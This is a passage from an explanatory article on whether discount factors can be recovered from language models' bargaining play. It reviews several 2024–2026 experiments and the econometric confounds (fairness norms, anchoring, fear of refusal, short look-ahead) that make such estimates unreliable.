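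People were about as willing to refuse a low offer from the AI as from a person, even when the AI's points were worthless to everyone. People in the second group rejected the AI's opening offer 18 times, each time making a counteroffer that would have left them with less than they had refused. When the AI's points could earn someone money, rejections almost disappeared. Fu and colleagues suggest that this was because refusing then meant hurting a person as well as punishing an unfair offer. The researchers had told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, but most worked out that the same might be true for others.

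GPT-5.4 behaved much like the students. It opened with an offer of exactly 40 in 253 of 260 games. It refused about 16 percent of people's opening offers, and in 40 of those 41 cases its counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it had refused. Its average counteroffer gave the human 58 points and kept 42, which were worth about 17 after the delay.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) found a larger difference between human and AI opponents. When people faced one of each, they offered 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. AI proposers also offered more to the opponent labelled human, 3.2 points compared with 2.6.

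The Osaka experiment used only one pair of discount factors, so it can't show whether offers to an AI respond to patience. With those factors fixed, replacing a human opponent with an AI changed the average offer by 3.5 points out of 100. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, waiting a month instead of a week changed the average demand by less, 2 points.

### Working backwards from human offers

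When chance alone decides who waits longer and everyone knows the delays, people with the shorter wait demand slightly more, as predicted, at least when compared as groups. This evidence does not justify inferring a person's discount factor from a deal.

In the Irvine experiment, the students' preference for equal splits made them look impossibly patient. In equilibrium, a responder gets the share she would demand as proposer, multiplied by her discount factor. On average, weekly players offered monthly players 45.9 percent, and monthly players demanded 52.1 percent when they went first, which implies a discount factor of 0.88 per round. But each rejection carried a 25 percent chance of ending the game, so the true figure can't be above 0.75. Taken literally, the offers imply that these students valued a dollar in a month at $1.17 today.

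Using only the gap between the two groups removes some of this distortion. If everyone discounts exponentially at the same annual rate, the gap in the first five games implies a rate of about 7 percent, and the gap in the last five implies about 31 percent. The students' time preferences probably did not change that much in an hour and a half. Equal splits also narrow the gap, so even the higher figure may be too low.

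The same problem appears in the Osaka game, where the equilibrium offer is the responder's discount factor times 0.4. People offered each other 41.7 on average, which implies a discount factor of 1.04. GPT-5.4 usually offered 40, which implies a discount factor of exactly 1, or complete patience, although the rules of the game set it at 0.4.

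## How is a discount factor recovered from a language model's play?

The method comes from *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, a 2024 Google Research study by Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, in which two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggled over the price of an item. The researchers gave neither copy a discount factor. They used the closing prices to work out an implicit discount factor, the one that would have led two rational bargainers to the same prices.

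The seller's cost was $1,000 and the buyer's value ranged from $1,000 to $2,900. Each copy knew both figures, and the seller went first. On each turn an agent wrote out its strategy and then a message, and the software passed on only the message. The message could only be an offer, a counteroffer, an acceptance, a rejection or an end to the conversation. The prompts did not mention a deadline, a fee for delay or the length of time between messages.

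One prompt described the agent as "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational". The other left out "patient" and described "a busy agent" who wanted "to close the deal quickly", even at a slightly worse price. Only the patient agent had instructions to keep negotiating after an acceptable offer if it thought it could do better, and to treat the other side's limit as its target price. Any difference in prices could therefore come from these instructions as well as from the wording about patience.

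### From a price to a discount factor

If the item costs the seller c, is worth v to the buyer and sells for p, the seller's share of the surplus is (p − c)/(v − c). Deng and colleagues report how far this share is above one half. They assume that both copies have the same discount factor δ, in which case Rubinstein's formula gives the opening player 1/(1 + δ). Solving for δ gives

δ = 1/share − 1

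Before using this formula, they checked one of the theory's predictions, that the seller's share should not depend on the size of the surplus. Under the busy prompt, the share settled at roughly 0.3 above one half once the buyer's value reached $2,000. They considered this enough evidence that the agents had "some kind of internal discount factors". The evidence is weak, because a seller that habitually asked for about four fifths of any surplus would pass the same test. They also averaged only over buyer values from $2,000 upwards, a range they chose because the curve looked stable there.

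The averages were 0.28 above one half for the busy agents and 0.13 above for the patient ones. For a buyer who values the item at $2,000, these averages give prices of $1,780 and $1,630. The busy seller's share is 0.78, so δ is 1/0.78 − 1, or 0.28. (It is a coincidence that this equals the busy agents' average above one half.) The patient seller's share is 0.63, so δ is 0.59. The patient agent's δ is higher, as expected, but both values are very low. Taken literally, they mean that a busy agent values a dollar two rounds away at 8 cents, and an agent told to be patient values it at 35 cents.

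Deng and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. They did not expect the agents to match the theory exactly, admit to "some uneasiness" about the right way to study such agents, and say that their results may change as models improve. Gemini 1.0 Ultra belongs to Google's first Gemini generation, from 2023, and by 2026 researchers were running bargaining experiments on Gemini-3-Pro. No one appears to have published a replication of the inversion on a newer model. The values 0.28 and 0.59 therefore describe one old model under two prompts, and we have no good reason to expect a current model to produce them.

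### How errors carry over

A small error in the share produces an error in δ about 1/share² times as large, which is 1.6 times at a share of 0.78 and 2.5 times at 0.63. If the patient seller's true share was 0.05 higher or lower than the measured one, the estimate of δ is off by about 0.13. The table shows both of the study's cases and a more patient one.

| Measured share | Implied δ | If the true share is 0.05 higher | If the true share is 0.05 lower |
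|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (busy) | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 0.63 (patient) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.08 |

Deng and colleagues give no margin of error for their averages. An error of 0.05 in each would not reverse the order of the two prompts, but it would make the size of the gap between them very uncertain. The method works worst for patient agents, whose shares are all close to one half. A δ of 0.95 implies a share of 0.513 and a δ of 0.99 implies 0.503, so telling them apart requires measuring the share to well within one percentage point.

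The formula also returns a number when its assumptions fail. In another experiment with the busy prompt, Deng and colleagues told the buyer the seller's cost but did not tell the seller the buyer's value. The average price was about halfway between cost and value. From that price, the formula would give a δ of 1, or complete patience, even though the agents still had instructions to hurry. The formula holds only when each side knows the other's limit, so Deng and colleagues attribute the change to the buyer's better information rather than to patience.

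Bergemann and colleagues had five models trade consumer goods with private price limits, and their results would be just as easy to misuse. When OpenAI's o3 bargained with itself, the seller opened and got 67.7 percent of the surplus. When DeepSeek-V3 did the same, the seller got 51.5 percent. The formula gives discount factors of 0.48 and 0.94, but these are very weak evidence of the models' patience because neither side knew the other's limit and there was no penalty for delay.

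### When the two sides differ

Deng and colleagues assumed equal patience because both agents ran on the same model with nearly mirror-image prompts. Later evidence makes this assumption doubtful. Liang and Xu removed every reference to discounting and time pressure from the prompts in 540 of their supply-contract negotiations. These negotiations are the closest equivalent to Deng's experiment on newer models. Each model bargained with a copy of itself, and the buyer opened in half of the runs.

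If both copies have the same δ, the buyer should get 1/(1 + δ) when it opens and δ/(1 + δ) when the seller opens. These shares average one half for any δ. The buyer's actual average share was 38.7 percent for GPT-5.2, 54.8 percent for Gemini-3-Pro and 91.9 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The buyer in this game knows more about demand than the seller, which could push the average above one half, but all three models faced the same game. At least for Qwen3-Max, two copies of one model seem to bargain very differently as buyer and as seller, and a shared discount factor can't explain that. Liang and Xu don't split these shares by who opened, so their figures can't be used to estimate separate discount factors either.

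With that split, the calculation is short. Let s1 be Ben's share when he opens and s2 be Ana's share when she opens. These are the x and y of the two equations for Rubinstein's game, which we can solve for the discount factors instead of the shares:

δ1 = (1 − s2)/s1

δ2 = (1 − s1)/s2

In the earlier example with no last round, Ben kept 0.714 when he opened and Ana kept 0.357 when she did. The formulas give 0.643/0.714 = 0.9 for Ben and 0.286/0.357 = 0.8 for Ana, which are the discount factors we started with.

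The two shares show which player is more impatient more reliably than they show how impatient either player is. The ratio s2/s1 equals (1 − δ1)/(1 − δ2). Here it is one half, because a round of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 10 percent for Ben and 20 percent for Ana. Estimates of how patient each player is depend on the first-mover advantage, the amount by which s1 and s2 together exceed 1, which is only 0.071 in this example. If we measured Ben's share as 0.664 instead of 0.714 and Ana's stayed the same, his estimated δ would be 0.97 and hers 0.94. If we measured his share as 0.764, the estimates would be 0.84 and 0.66.

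If the two shares add up to less than 1, both estimates exceed 1, and the players can't be following Rubinstein's equilibrium with ordinary discounting. A researcher can check this from prices without knowing either side's limit, because the shares add up to more than 1 only if the price is higher when the seller opens. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports average prices for a camera when each side opens. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the price was $432.10 when the seller opened at $520 and $422.60 when the buyer opened, as the theory requires. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it was $476.00 when the seller opened and $485.60 when the buyer did, so both implied discount factors would be above 1.

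Those experiments also show a problem with swapping who opens. The swap changes which number comes first, and the model may be reacting to that number. When Gemini 1.5 Pro's seller started at $550 instead of $520, the final price rose by $12.50, more than the $9.50 difference between games the seller opened and games the buyer opened.

### What a responder will accept

The swap method infers Ana's patience partly from what Ben offers her, so it depends on Ben judging her correctly. A more direct method is to make Ana a series of offers and find the lowest one she accepts. In theory, this threshold equals her continuation value, which is the amount she expects to get if she refuses, discounted by one round.

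A single refusal reveals little about a player's patience, because it also depends on what the player expects to get. In one of the conversations that Deng and colleagues reproduce, the seller's cost was $1,000 and the buyer offered $1,050. The seller refused, saying it believed it could get a higher price, and eventually sold for $1,100. By refusing, it gave up a guaranteed gain of $50. The buyer's limit of $1,100 was hidden from the seller, so the refusal could have come from a patient seller expecting a little more or an impatient one expecting a lot more. The seller was also following an order to keep negotiating. In a similar conversation, the seller refused the same offer and the buyer left without a deal.

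A researcher can remove the uncertainty about expectations by fixing what the player receives after a refusal. Suppose that if Ana refuses, she will receive $50 in the next round for certain. If she accepts $40 or more and refuses anything less, her δ is 40/50, or 0.8. If the offers come in steps of $5 and the lowest she accepts is $40, her threshold is between $35 and $40, which puts δ between 0.7 and 0.8. Raising the later payment to $100 would halve that range.

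Unlike equilibrium shares, the same design lets the researcher trace out the whole discount function, not just the discount on one round, by varying the delay. If the $50 comes two rounds later, for example, an exponential discounter with a δ of 0.8 should accept anything above $32. But the task no longer involves much bargaining, and it comes close to asking the model to choose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one.

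This method assumes that the model has a threshold. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) presented twelve models with a fixed schedule of offers and varied the payoff for refusing. Only one model's threshold was where that payoff implied. Two others' thresholds moved in the right direction but not far enough, two moved in the wrong direction, and three models had no threshold. One of those three accepted every offer in all 540 games, including 10 points when refusing guaranteed 40.

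That last model probably wasn't comparing the two payoffs at all, but a discount factor fitted to its choices would be 0.25 or less, which could make it look extremely impatient. A model that refused every offer would look impossibly patient for the same reason. So before estimating δ from a threshold, a researcher should check that the threshold rises when the payoff from refusing rises.

### Using every offer and reply

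Real responses are noisier than a sharp threshold suggests. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an acceptance on one run and a refusal on the next. A noisy-choice model allows for this by making acceptance more likely as the offer improves:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(a − δW)))

Here a is the offer, W is what the responder will get next round after refusing, and μ measures how consistently the responder picks the better option. When a equals δW, the responder accepts half the time. If μ is zero, the responder accepts half the time whatever the offer. If μ is very large, the responder accepts almost every offer above δW and refuses almost every offer below it.

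Suppose W is $50 and we make Ana thirty offers, ten each of $35, $40 and $45. She accepts three, five and seven, respectively. This pattern is most probable when δ is 0.8 and μ is 0.17 per dollar, so we take those values as our estimates. The offer she accepts half the time, $40, determines δ, and how steeply acceptances rise with the offer determines μ. With only thirty replies, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for δ runs from about 0.71 to 0.89.

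In a full bargaining game, W isn't fixed, because it depends on how the players will act later. For each candidate δ, the researcher has to calculate what a refusal is worth, given that both players will sometimes make mistakes. Economists call this kind of model a quantal response equilibrium. If the game has a last round, she can work backwards from it. Otherwise, she has to find values that are consistent from one round to the next. She then calculates the probability of every offer and reply in the transcripts and keeps the δ that makes the transcripts as a whole most likely. Each player can have a separate δ, and the method uses the refusals, late agreements and failed talks that inverting closing prices ignores.

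This method requires more assumptions, though, because the researcher has to specify what each agent wants and what it believes about the other. If she leaves out a preference for equal splits, the estimate of δ will include some of that preference's effect. The consistency parameter also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Liang and Xu ran their models at the default temperature of 1.0. At a lower temperature, the same model would probably look more consistent without being any more patient.

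Repeating one game many times may add little information. In the Osaka experiment, GPT-5.4 made the same opening offer in nearly every game, so the researchers learned almost nothing new from the later openings. Varying the sum, the order of play or the payoff from refusing would be more informative.

Researchers should first test any of these estimators on play with a known discount factor. If simulated players follow the equilibrium with a δ of 0.8, the estimate should be 0.8. The games of Shapira and colleagues could provide a harder test with real models, because they assign each player a discount factor and record both the final split and the stage at which it was reached. A wrong estimate there could mean that the estimator is flawed or that the model did not play according to its assigned discount factor.

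### Counting rounds and concessions

Bergemann and colleagues describe how a model bargains without assuming that its play is in equilibrium. They define "temporal patience" as the average number of rounds before a negotiation ends, with or without a deal. They also measure the concession rate, the fraction of its remaining possible gain that an agent gives up each round. If a seller who would accept as little as $100 lowers her price from $200 to $150, her concession rate for that round is 0.5.

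Bergemann and colleagues calculated negotiation length and concession rate for five models in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations, each lasting at most ten rounds. Among the buyers, Gemini-2.5-Flash had the shortest negotiations, averaging 5.72 rounds, the highest concession rate, at 0.67, and the lowest share of the surplus, at 24.3 percent. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 7.07 rounds and did much better. The researchers associate patience in this sense with stronger bargaining.

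But temporal patience measures persistence, and it doesn't show how an agent values a later payoff. In this tournament, a deal in the tenth round paid as much as the same deal in the first, so an agent lost nothing by continuing. In Rubinstein's game, where delay reduces a deal's value, a pair of very patient players and a pair of very impatient ones would both agree in the first round, so their temporal patience would be identical. The number of rounds also depends on the opponent, and it falls when an agent walks out early. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed to reach a deal in 13.6 percent of its negotiations as a buyer, even though a profitable deal was always possible. The prompts also included advice on pacing concessions, so some of the persistence may come from following that advice.

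Concession rates are no easier to interpret, because a seller that concedes quickly isn't necessarily impatient. As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any other model, at 0.55 per round, but it also got the largest share of the surplus of any seller, 77 percent, because it opened at about three times its cost and had plenty of room to come down. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model.

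*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) uses related measures of how rigid an agent's concessions are and how much they come in bursts. In one version of its game, the agents exchanged only numbers, and any price between $225,000 and $235,000 would have left neither side worse off. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04 on the rigidity index, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as a seller, slightly above the human range of 0.60 to 0.65. Both models nonetheless consistently settled at $225,000, the worst price in that range for the seller, while people settled at around $230,000.

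## What besides impatience could produce the same offers?

Suppose a seller has no time preference and, out of habit, always holds out for 78 percent of the surplus. If her cost is $1,000 and the buyer values the item at $2,000, she sells for $1,780. If the buyer values it at $2,900, she sells for $2,482. Rubinstein's formula gives a discount factor of 0.28 for both prices, the same value Deng and colleagues got for their busy agents. Her share also stays constant as the surplus grows, which they took as evidence of an internal discount factor.

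The theorem behind the formula, which *Information Bargaining* (2025) restates, gives the share that follows from a discount factor. The converse doesn't follow, so a proposer who gets 78 percent need not have a δ of 0.28, or any δ. Every constant share between 50 and 100 percent matches some discount factor, so we can't tell from a constant share whether it comes from impatience or habit.

Changing who opens helps detect some habits. If the seller gets 78 percent whoever opens, the two-share formulas give both players a δ of 1, so this pair looks completely patient by one method and very impatient by the other. But if the habit is that whoever opens takes 78 percent, the pair behaves just like two players with a δ of 0.28, and swapping the opener can't distinguish them. The researcher then has to change how much the players lose by delaying. If each refusal carries a 25 percent chance of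 ending the talks, the impatient pair's effective δ falls to 0.21 and the opener's share rises to 83 percent, while the habitual pair still splits the money 78 to 22.

Inferring δ from offers also assumes that the players accept the first offer, whereas language models usually haggle. With a δ of 0.28 and a surplus of $1,000, a seller should never refuse a gain of more than $280, because even the whole surplus would be worth only $280 to her if it came a round later. If she refuses $500, either her δ is higher than 0.28 or she isn't comparing the gain now with what she could get later. Uncertainty about the other side's patience can make delay rational, but then the 1/(1 + δ) formula doesn't apply.

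Liang and Xu provide the most direct evidence that models don't need a discount factor to bargain as they do. They compared 540 supply-contract negotiations in which the prompt and payoffs included δ with 540 that had no discounting. In both sets, the agents captured most of the available surplus but took several rounds to do it, and the same differences appeared in how each developer's models divided it. Removing δ mainly made the negotiations longer, so something other than the announced discount factor seems to have produced the main pattern of splits.

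### Splits in games without delay

Time preference can't affect the offer in an ultimatum game, because there is no later round. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six language models propose splits of sums from $10 to $10,000, with fifty runs of each version. The table shows the average share each model offered. The last column is the share offered divided by the share kept, which is the discount factor we would get if we mistook these offers for accepted opening offers in Rubinstein's game with equally patient players.

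| Model | Average share offered | Discount factor the formula would give |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 1.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 2.12 |

Four of the six values look like ordinary discount factors, although the game has no future payoffs to discount. GPT-5 mini played close to the equilibrium of a one-round game, in which the proposer keeps almost everything, but the formula would make it the most impatient of the six. It also passes the constancy test, since its share barely changed between $10 and $10,000.

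A model that always offers half would get a discount factor of 1, so a norm of equal division makes a proposer look patient, as it did with the students in Irvine. Most of these models are small, and all but GPT-5 mini ran on an ordinary laptop. The percentages may not hold for larger models, but the problem with inferring a discount factor from offers doesn't depend on them.

### Generosity and fear of refusal

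A proposer may offer a lot because it wants the other player to have the money or because it fears a refusal. Economists separate these motives by comparing the ultimatum game, in which the other player can refuse the offer, with the dictator game, in which the other player has to take whatever the proposer gives. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models on both games, with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees and 150 queries for each version.

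Five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game, where the other player can't: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and, except at the largest sum, GPT-3.5 Turbo. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game it most commonly offered one rupee but often offered more, and in its chain of thought it considered how little it could offer without being refused. The risk of refusal probably explains most of its generosity.

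It can't explain the behaviour of the other five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave more when refusal was impossible. Polachek and colleagues conclude that such models fail to distinguish the two games. Nine of the ten models also offered a smaller share when the prompt gave them 493 rupees to start with. A discount factor inferred from their offers would also be lower, although nothing about time had changed.

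The models in Araujo and Uhlig's study also often cited the risk of refusal when explaining their offers. Many described it as the main danger and recommended giving up money to avoid it, and Mistral 7B advised one person to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated reason may not be what produced the offer. The models' answers as responders suggest that they offered more than they needed to avoid refusal. Llama 3.3 70B offered 44 percent on average, but as a responder it answered that it would accept 10 percent.

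Caution also appears when a refusal doesn't end the game. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns, with no discounting. Each player knew what the chips were worth to itself but not to the others. Groups of GPT-4o agents captured about as much of the possible gain as groups of people, 62 percent against 59 percent in the medium-difficulty version. But GPT-4o proposed more generous trades, which the other agents usually accepted. Programs that calculated the odds of acceptance made much greedier proposals. The other players refused many of these, but the programs still captured more of the gain overall. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the other model in the study, date from 2024, so newer models may be less cautious.

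Fear can bias an estimate of δ in either direction. An opener who offers more to avoid a refusal looks patient under the 1/(1 + δ) formula, while a responder who accepts a poor offer for fear that the talks will collapse looks impatient. A researcher can isolate the fear of collapse by changing what a collapse pays. Suppose Ana accepts $40 now when she could otherwise have $50 next round. She may have a δ of 0.8, or she may be perfectly patient but think the talks have a 20 percent chance of collapsing and leaving her with nothing. If the researcher promises her $20 after a collapse, she will hold out for $44 if she is patient but worried, but will still accept $40 if she is impatient and doesn't expect a collapse.

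### Opening numbers

Some models settle near a particular number whatever the circumstances. *LLM Rationalis?* had models negotiate the price of a house, with both sides able to accept anything from $225,000 to $235,000. In some versions, the researchers told one side that it was under time pressure and had a poor alternative to a deal. When the prompt also described the house and its neighbourhood, the median price was $235,000 for GPT-4.1-nano and $225,000 for GPT-4o-mini, whichever side was weaker. Without the description, GPT-4.1-nano's price was $2,500 lower when the seller was weaker than when the buyer was, as theory predicts, but GPT-4o-mini's still didn't change.

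If the seller made the first offer in a Rubinstein game, a price of $235,000 gives the seller the entire surplus and implies a discount factor δ of zero. At $225,000 the seller gets nothing, and no value of δ fits. The formula would place these two models at opposite extremes of patience, even though neither model's price depended on which side was in a hurry.

In Rubinstein's equilibrium, a refused offer has no effect on what follows, so an experimenter could test for this kind of anchoring by starting each game with a scripted offer that no one should accept and varying how bad it is. If a worse opening changes the final price, the agents are responding to the number itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro probably was when its seller opened $30 higher and got a better price, although the buyer did not have to refuse that opening offer.

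### Deadlines, short look-ahead and beliefs

A model may assume a deadline even when nobody mentions one. If two players with a δ of 0.9 both expect exactly three rounds, the opener gets 91 percent. Applying the formula for an endless game to that share gives a δ of 0.10.

Even an agent with a known discount factor may follow neither formula. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a program that calculates bargaining offers from both players' discount factors. A known last round makes offers swing when players are patient. To smooth out these swings, the program blends the exact offer with the offer for an endless game, giving the exact offer more weight as the deadline approaches. Inverting either formula would therefore give the wrong δ, even though δ is written in the program's code. To avoid this problem in an experiment,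 the researcher can announce either the last round or a constant chance that the game continues. She can then add one round and check whether the offers swing as they should.

An agent that doesn't look ahead behaves much like one that doesn't care about the future. If neither Ben nor Ana considers that Ana could make a counteroffer, Ben demands almost everything and Ana accepts. An observer would infer a δ of zero for both, though both may be perfectly patient about any later payoff they notice. A task that guarantees a payment after a refusal removes the need to plan. If a model looks patient in that task but impatient in a full game, the likely cause is poor planning.

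Beliefs about the opponent are harder to remove, because Ben's best demand depends on what he thinks Ana will accept. Suppose that Ben's δ is 0.9 and Ana's is 0.8, but Ben thinks hers is 0.5. He then demands 91 percent instead of 71 percent. An observer who knows Ana's δ and assumes that Ben does too would infer that Ben's δ is 0.975, mistaking his error about Ana for extra patience.

Models change their offers depending on who the opponent is. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the DeepSeek model offered about 27 percentage points more to a human than to an AI, while Gemma offered about 24 points less. Offers also depended on whose money was at stake. With $10 to split, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 percent when it played for itself against another AI, and about 20 percent when it advised a person. Shapira and colleagues run some games in which both discount factors are public and others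 in which players know only their own. Comparing the two shows how much of a split depends on guesses about the opponent's patience, though a model could still misjudge how a patient opponent will play even when it knows the discount factor.

### Why more data would not settle it

More transcripts of the same game wouldn't rule out these explanations. Take again the case in which Ana accepts $40 but nothing less when refusing guarantees her $50 next round. At least two descriptions of her fit:

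Her δ is 0.8: 0.8 × $50 = $40

Her δ is 1, but refusing an offer bothers her as much as losing $10: $50 − $10 = $40

A δ of 0.9 and a $5 dislike of refusing would also produce her $40 threshold, as would countless other pairs. If we repeated the choice a million times, we would know the threshold very precisely but still not her discount factor. In a language model, the $10 dislike of refusing could represent a trained habit of agreeing with people.

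Economists meet this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person chooses repeatedly among a few options and each choice affects both her current payoff and the situation she faces next. Researchers can't separate the discount factor from the payoffs using choices alone unless they restrict what the payoffs can be. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) traces this general result to John Rust in 1994 and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. It infers an agent's goals by looking for a reward function that makes the agent's behaviour sensible, but a different discount factor can make the same behaviour sensible with different rewards.

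The usual remedy is to change something that affects only future payoffs. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, and *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) gives the example of a government programme that mainly subsidised firms' future production rather than their upfront investment. For Ana, we could raise the payment after a refusal from $50 to $100. If her δ is 0.8, her threshold rises to $80. If she is instead perfectly patient but dislikes refusing, it rises to $90. Dividing the increase in her threshold by the increase in the later payment gives her δ, as long as her dislike of refusing stays the same.

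Abbring and Daljord (2018) showed in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that even this kind of variation only narrows the discount factor to a finite set, which may contain more than one value. For example, suppose we change what Ana gets after a refusal, adding $50 next round and taking away $50 the round after, and her threshold rises by $12. Then 50δ − 50δ² = 12, which holds for both δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.6. Changing the payment in only one future round avoids the ambiguity here. Abbring and Daljord also found that an exclusion restriction rules out some patterns of choice, so the data can sometimes show that the restriction is wrong.

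This remedy is hard to apply in a full bargaining game. If we raise what Ana can win next round, Ben may expect her to hold out and change his offer now. A scripted opponent or a guaranteed payment after refusal prevents this. Otherwise the researcher has to make an assumption about the payoffs. Inverting Rubinstein's formula requires a very strong one, that each agent values its own money in proportion to the amount and cares about nothing else.

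### Fitting the explanations together

Another approach is to estimate several rival explanations together in one statistical model. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) do this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* for three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). They use three social dilemmas, games in which what is best for one player may be bad for the other or for the environment. In the first, players contribute to a public good. In the second, they contribute to reduce the risk of a shared loss, and in the third, they draw on a resource that they can use up.

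Each game lasts one to five rounds, and in each round the model picks a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt states the number of rounds and the rule that the scripted partner follows, so the model doesn't have to guess the deadline or the partner's behaviour. The probability that it picks action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × F(a) + ω × S(a)] + ε/11

F(a) is the probability of picking a when the agent plans to the end of the game and discounts each later round by δ. S(a) is the probability when it considers only the current round. The number ω is how often it looks only at the current round, and ε is how often it picks at random. Both probabilities also allow for inconsistent choices and a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action. The agent's preferences are represented by four weights, on its own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between them and the environmental result.

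Choices can help separate discounting from occasional short-sightedness because the two have different effects. Suppose an agent can take 10 tokens now or a larger number next round. An agent with a δ of 0.5 and no noise takes the 10 tokens if the later reward is below 20 and waits if it is above 20. An agent with a δ of 1 that looks ahead half the time waits in half of its choices, whether the later reward is 15 or 30. A researcher who tested only one reward size could confuse the two. Abels and colleagues varied the length of the game, the payoffs and the partner's rule across 500 scenarios per game, and repeated 100 of those scenarios ten times to measure how inconsistent the choices were.

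They then tested the fitted model on scenarios they had not used to fit it. It predicted choices better than a version that also had fitted preferences but assumed near-perfect planning and no discounting. Because that version also left out short-sightedness, repetition and random choices, the comparison doesn't show that discounting contributed to the improvement. The paper reports the estimated preference weights but no estimated discount factors.

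The games may also contain little information about δ. In a one-round game, there is nothing to discount. In the public-goods game with a partner who always contributes the same amount, a contribution now doesn't affect later earnings, so a player who cares only about its own money would make the same choice whatever its δ. The estimation starts from a prior, an initial guess about δ that averages 0.8, and updates it with the data. If the choices carry little information about discounting, the estimate would stay near 0.8.

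The estimates changed most clearly between the games and fifteen tests of social and environmental preferences, ten of them established and five designed for the study. With no persona in the prompt, all three models appeared to give the other player's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests. In the games, the estimated weight on the other player's payoff was close to zero. Impatience and poor planning could explain part of this difference, if the models undervalued the later benefits of cooperating, but not all of it. When Abels and colleagues looked only at the last round, which has no future to discount, the models still kept more for themselves than expected from the tests.

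Parameters fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model perfectly followed its persona's preferences. This is useful evidence that the fitted model captures something stable, but all the parameters were carried over together, so a δ and an ω that are both too low could offset each other and still predict well. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that a small contribution could reflect indifference to the partner, short-sightedness or discounting, and that estimating the parameters jointly doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

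They haven't applied the method to bargaining, where an agent usually doesn't know how its opponent will reply. The model would need more parameters there, to describe what each agent expects the other to do. They warn that without these parameters, mistaken expectations could bias the estimated preferences. In bargaining, such expectations could just as easily bias the estimate of δ.

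## Do models respond correctly to a discount factor they are told?

If a model can't act on a discount factor written in its prompt, a discount factor inferred from its play means little. Experimenters can test this directly, because they can work out how a model ought to bargain given the discount factor they announce. The most detailed test so far is Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, with 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When the announced discount factors changed, the split moved in the direction theory predicts, but only about two fifths as far.

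### A contract between players of known patience

In the experiment, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 or 40 units, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. At the best quantity, the surplus is about $2,160 with high demand and $960 with low demand. The buyer and seller take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they never agree.

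Each prompt gave both sides' discount factors and the discounting formula, which multiplies profit by δ once for every round after the first. The four pairs of discount factors, with the seller's first, were: (0.9, 0.9), (0.9, 0.7), (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9). In the main experiment of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

The correct split is harder to calculate than in Rubinstein's game because the seller doesn't know whether the buyer's demand is high or low. A buyer with high demand would like to appear to have low demand, since a seller who thinks there is less profit to share will settle for less. Liang and Xu's benchmark is therefore a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, based on a 2015 model by Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Lu. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan is best from every point onward given their beliefs about the other player, and players update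 those beliefs by the rules of probability as offers come in.

If the buyer opens, the quantity she asks for reveals her demand, and the two agree in the first round. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average across all conditions.

Liang and Xu's benchmark seems to leave out the ten-round limit, although the models were told about it. In the simpler game, where the seller knows the demand, a buyer who makes the first offer gets an average of 47.3 percent of the surplus across the four pairs with no limit and 41.8 percent with ten rounds. The benchmark figure is 47.1 percent, close to the result with no limit. The limit matters much less when we average over who makes the first offer. In the simpler game, it then changes the buyer's share by 0.2 percentage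 points in the two most unequal pairs, by 2.7 points when the buyer's discount factor is 0.7, and not at all when both discount factors are 0.9.

### Slow agreements

The models reached a deal in 98.9 percent of negotiations and captured 95.4 percent of the possible surplus before discounting. But they took 2.98 rounds on average instead of 1.25, and after discounting only 66.2 percent of the surplus was left, compared with 96.4 percent in the benchmark.

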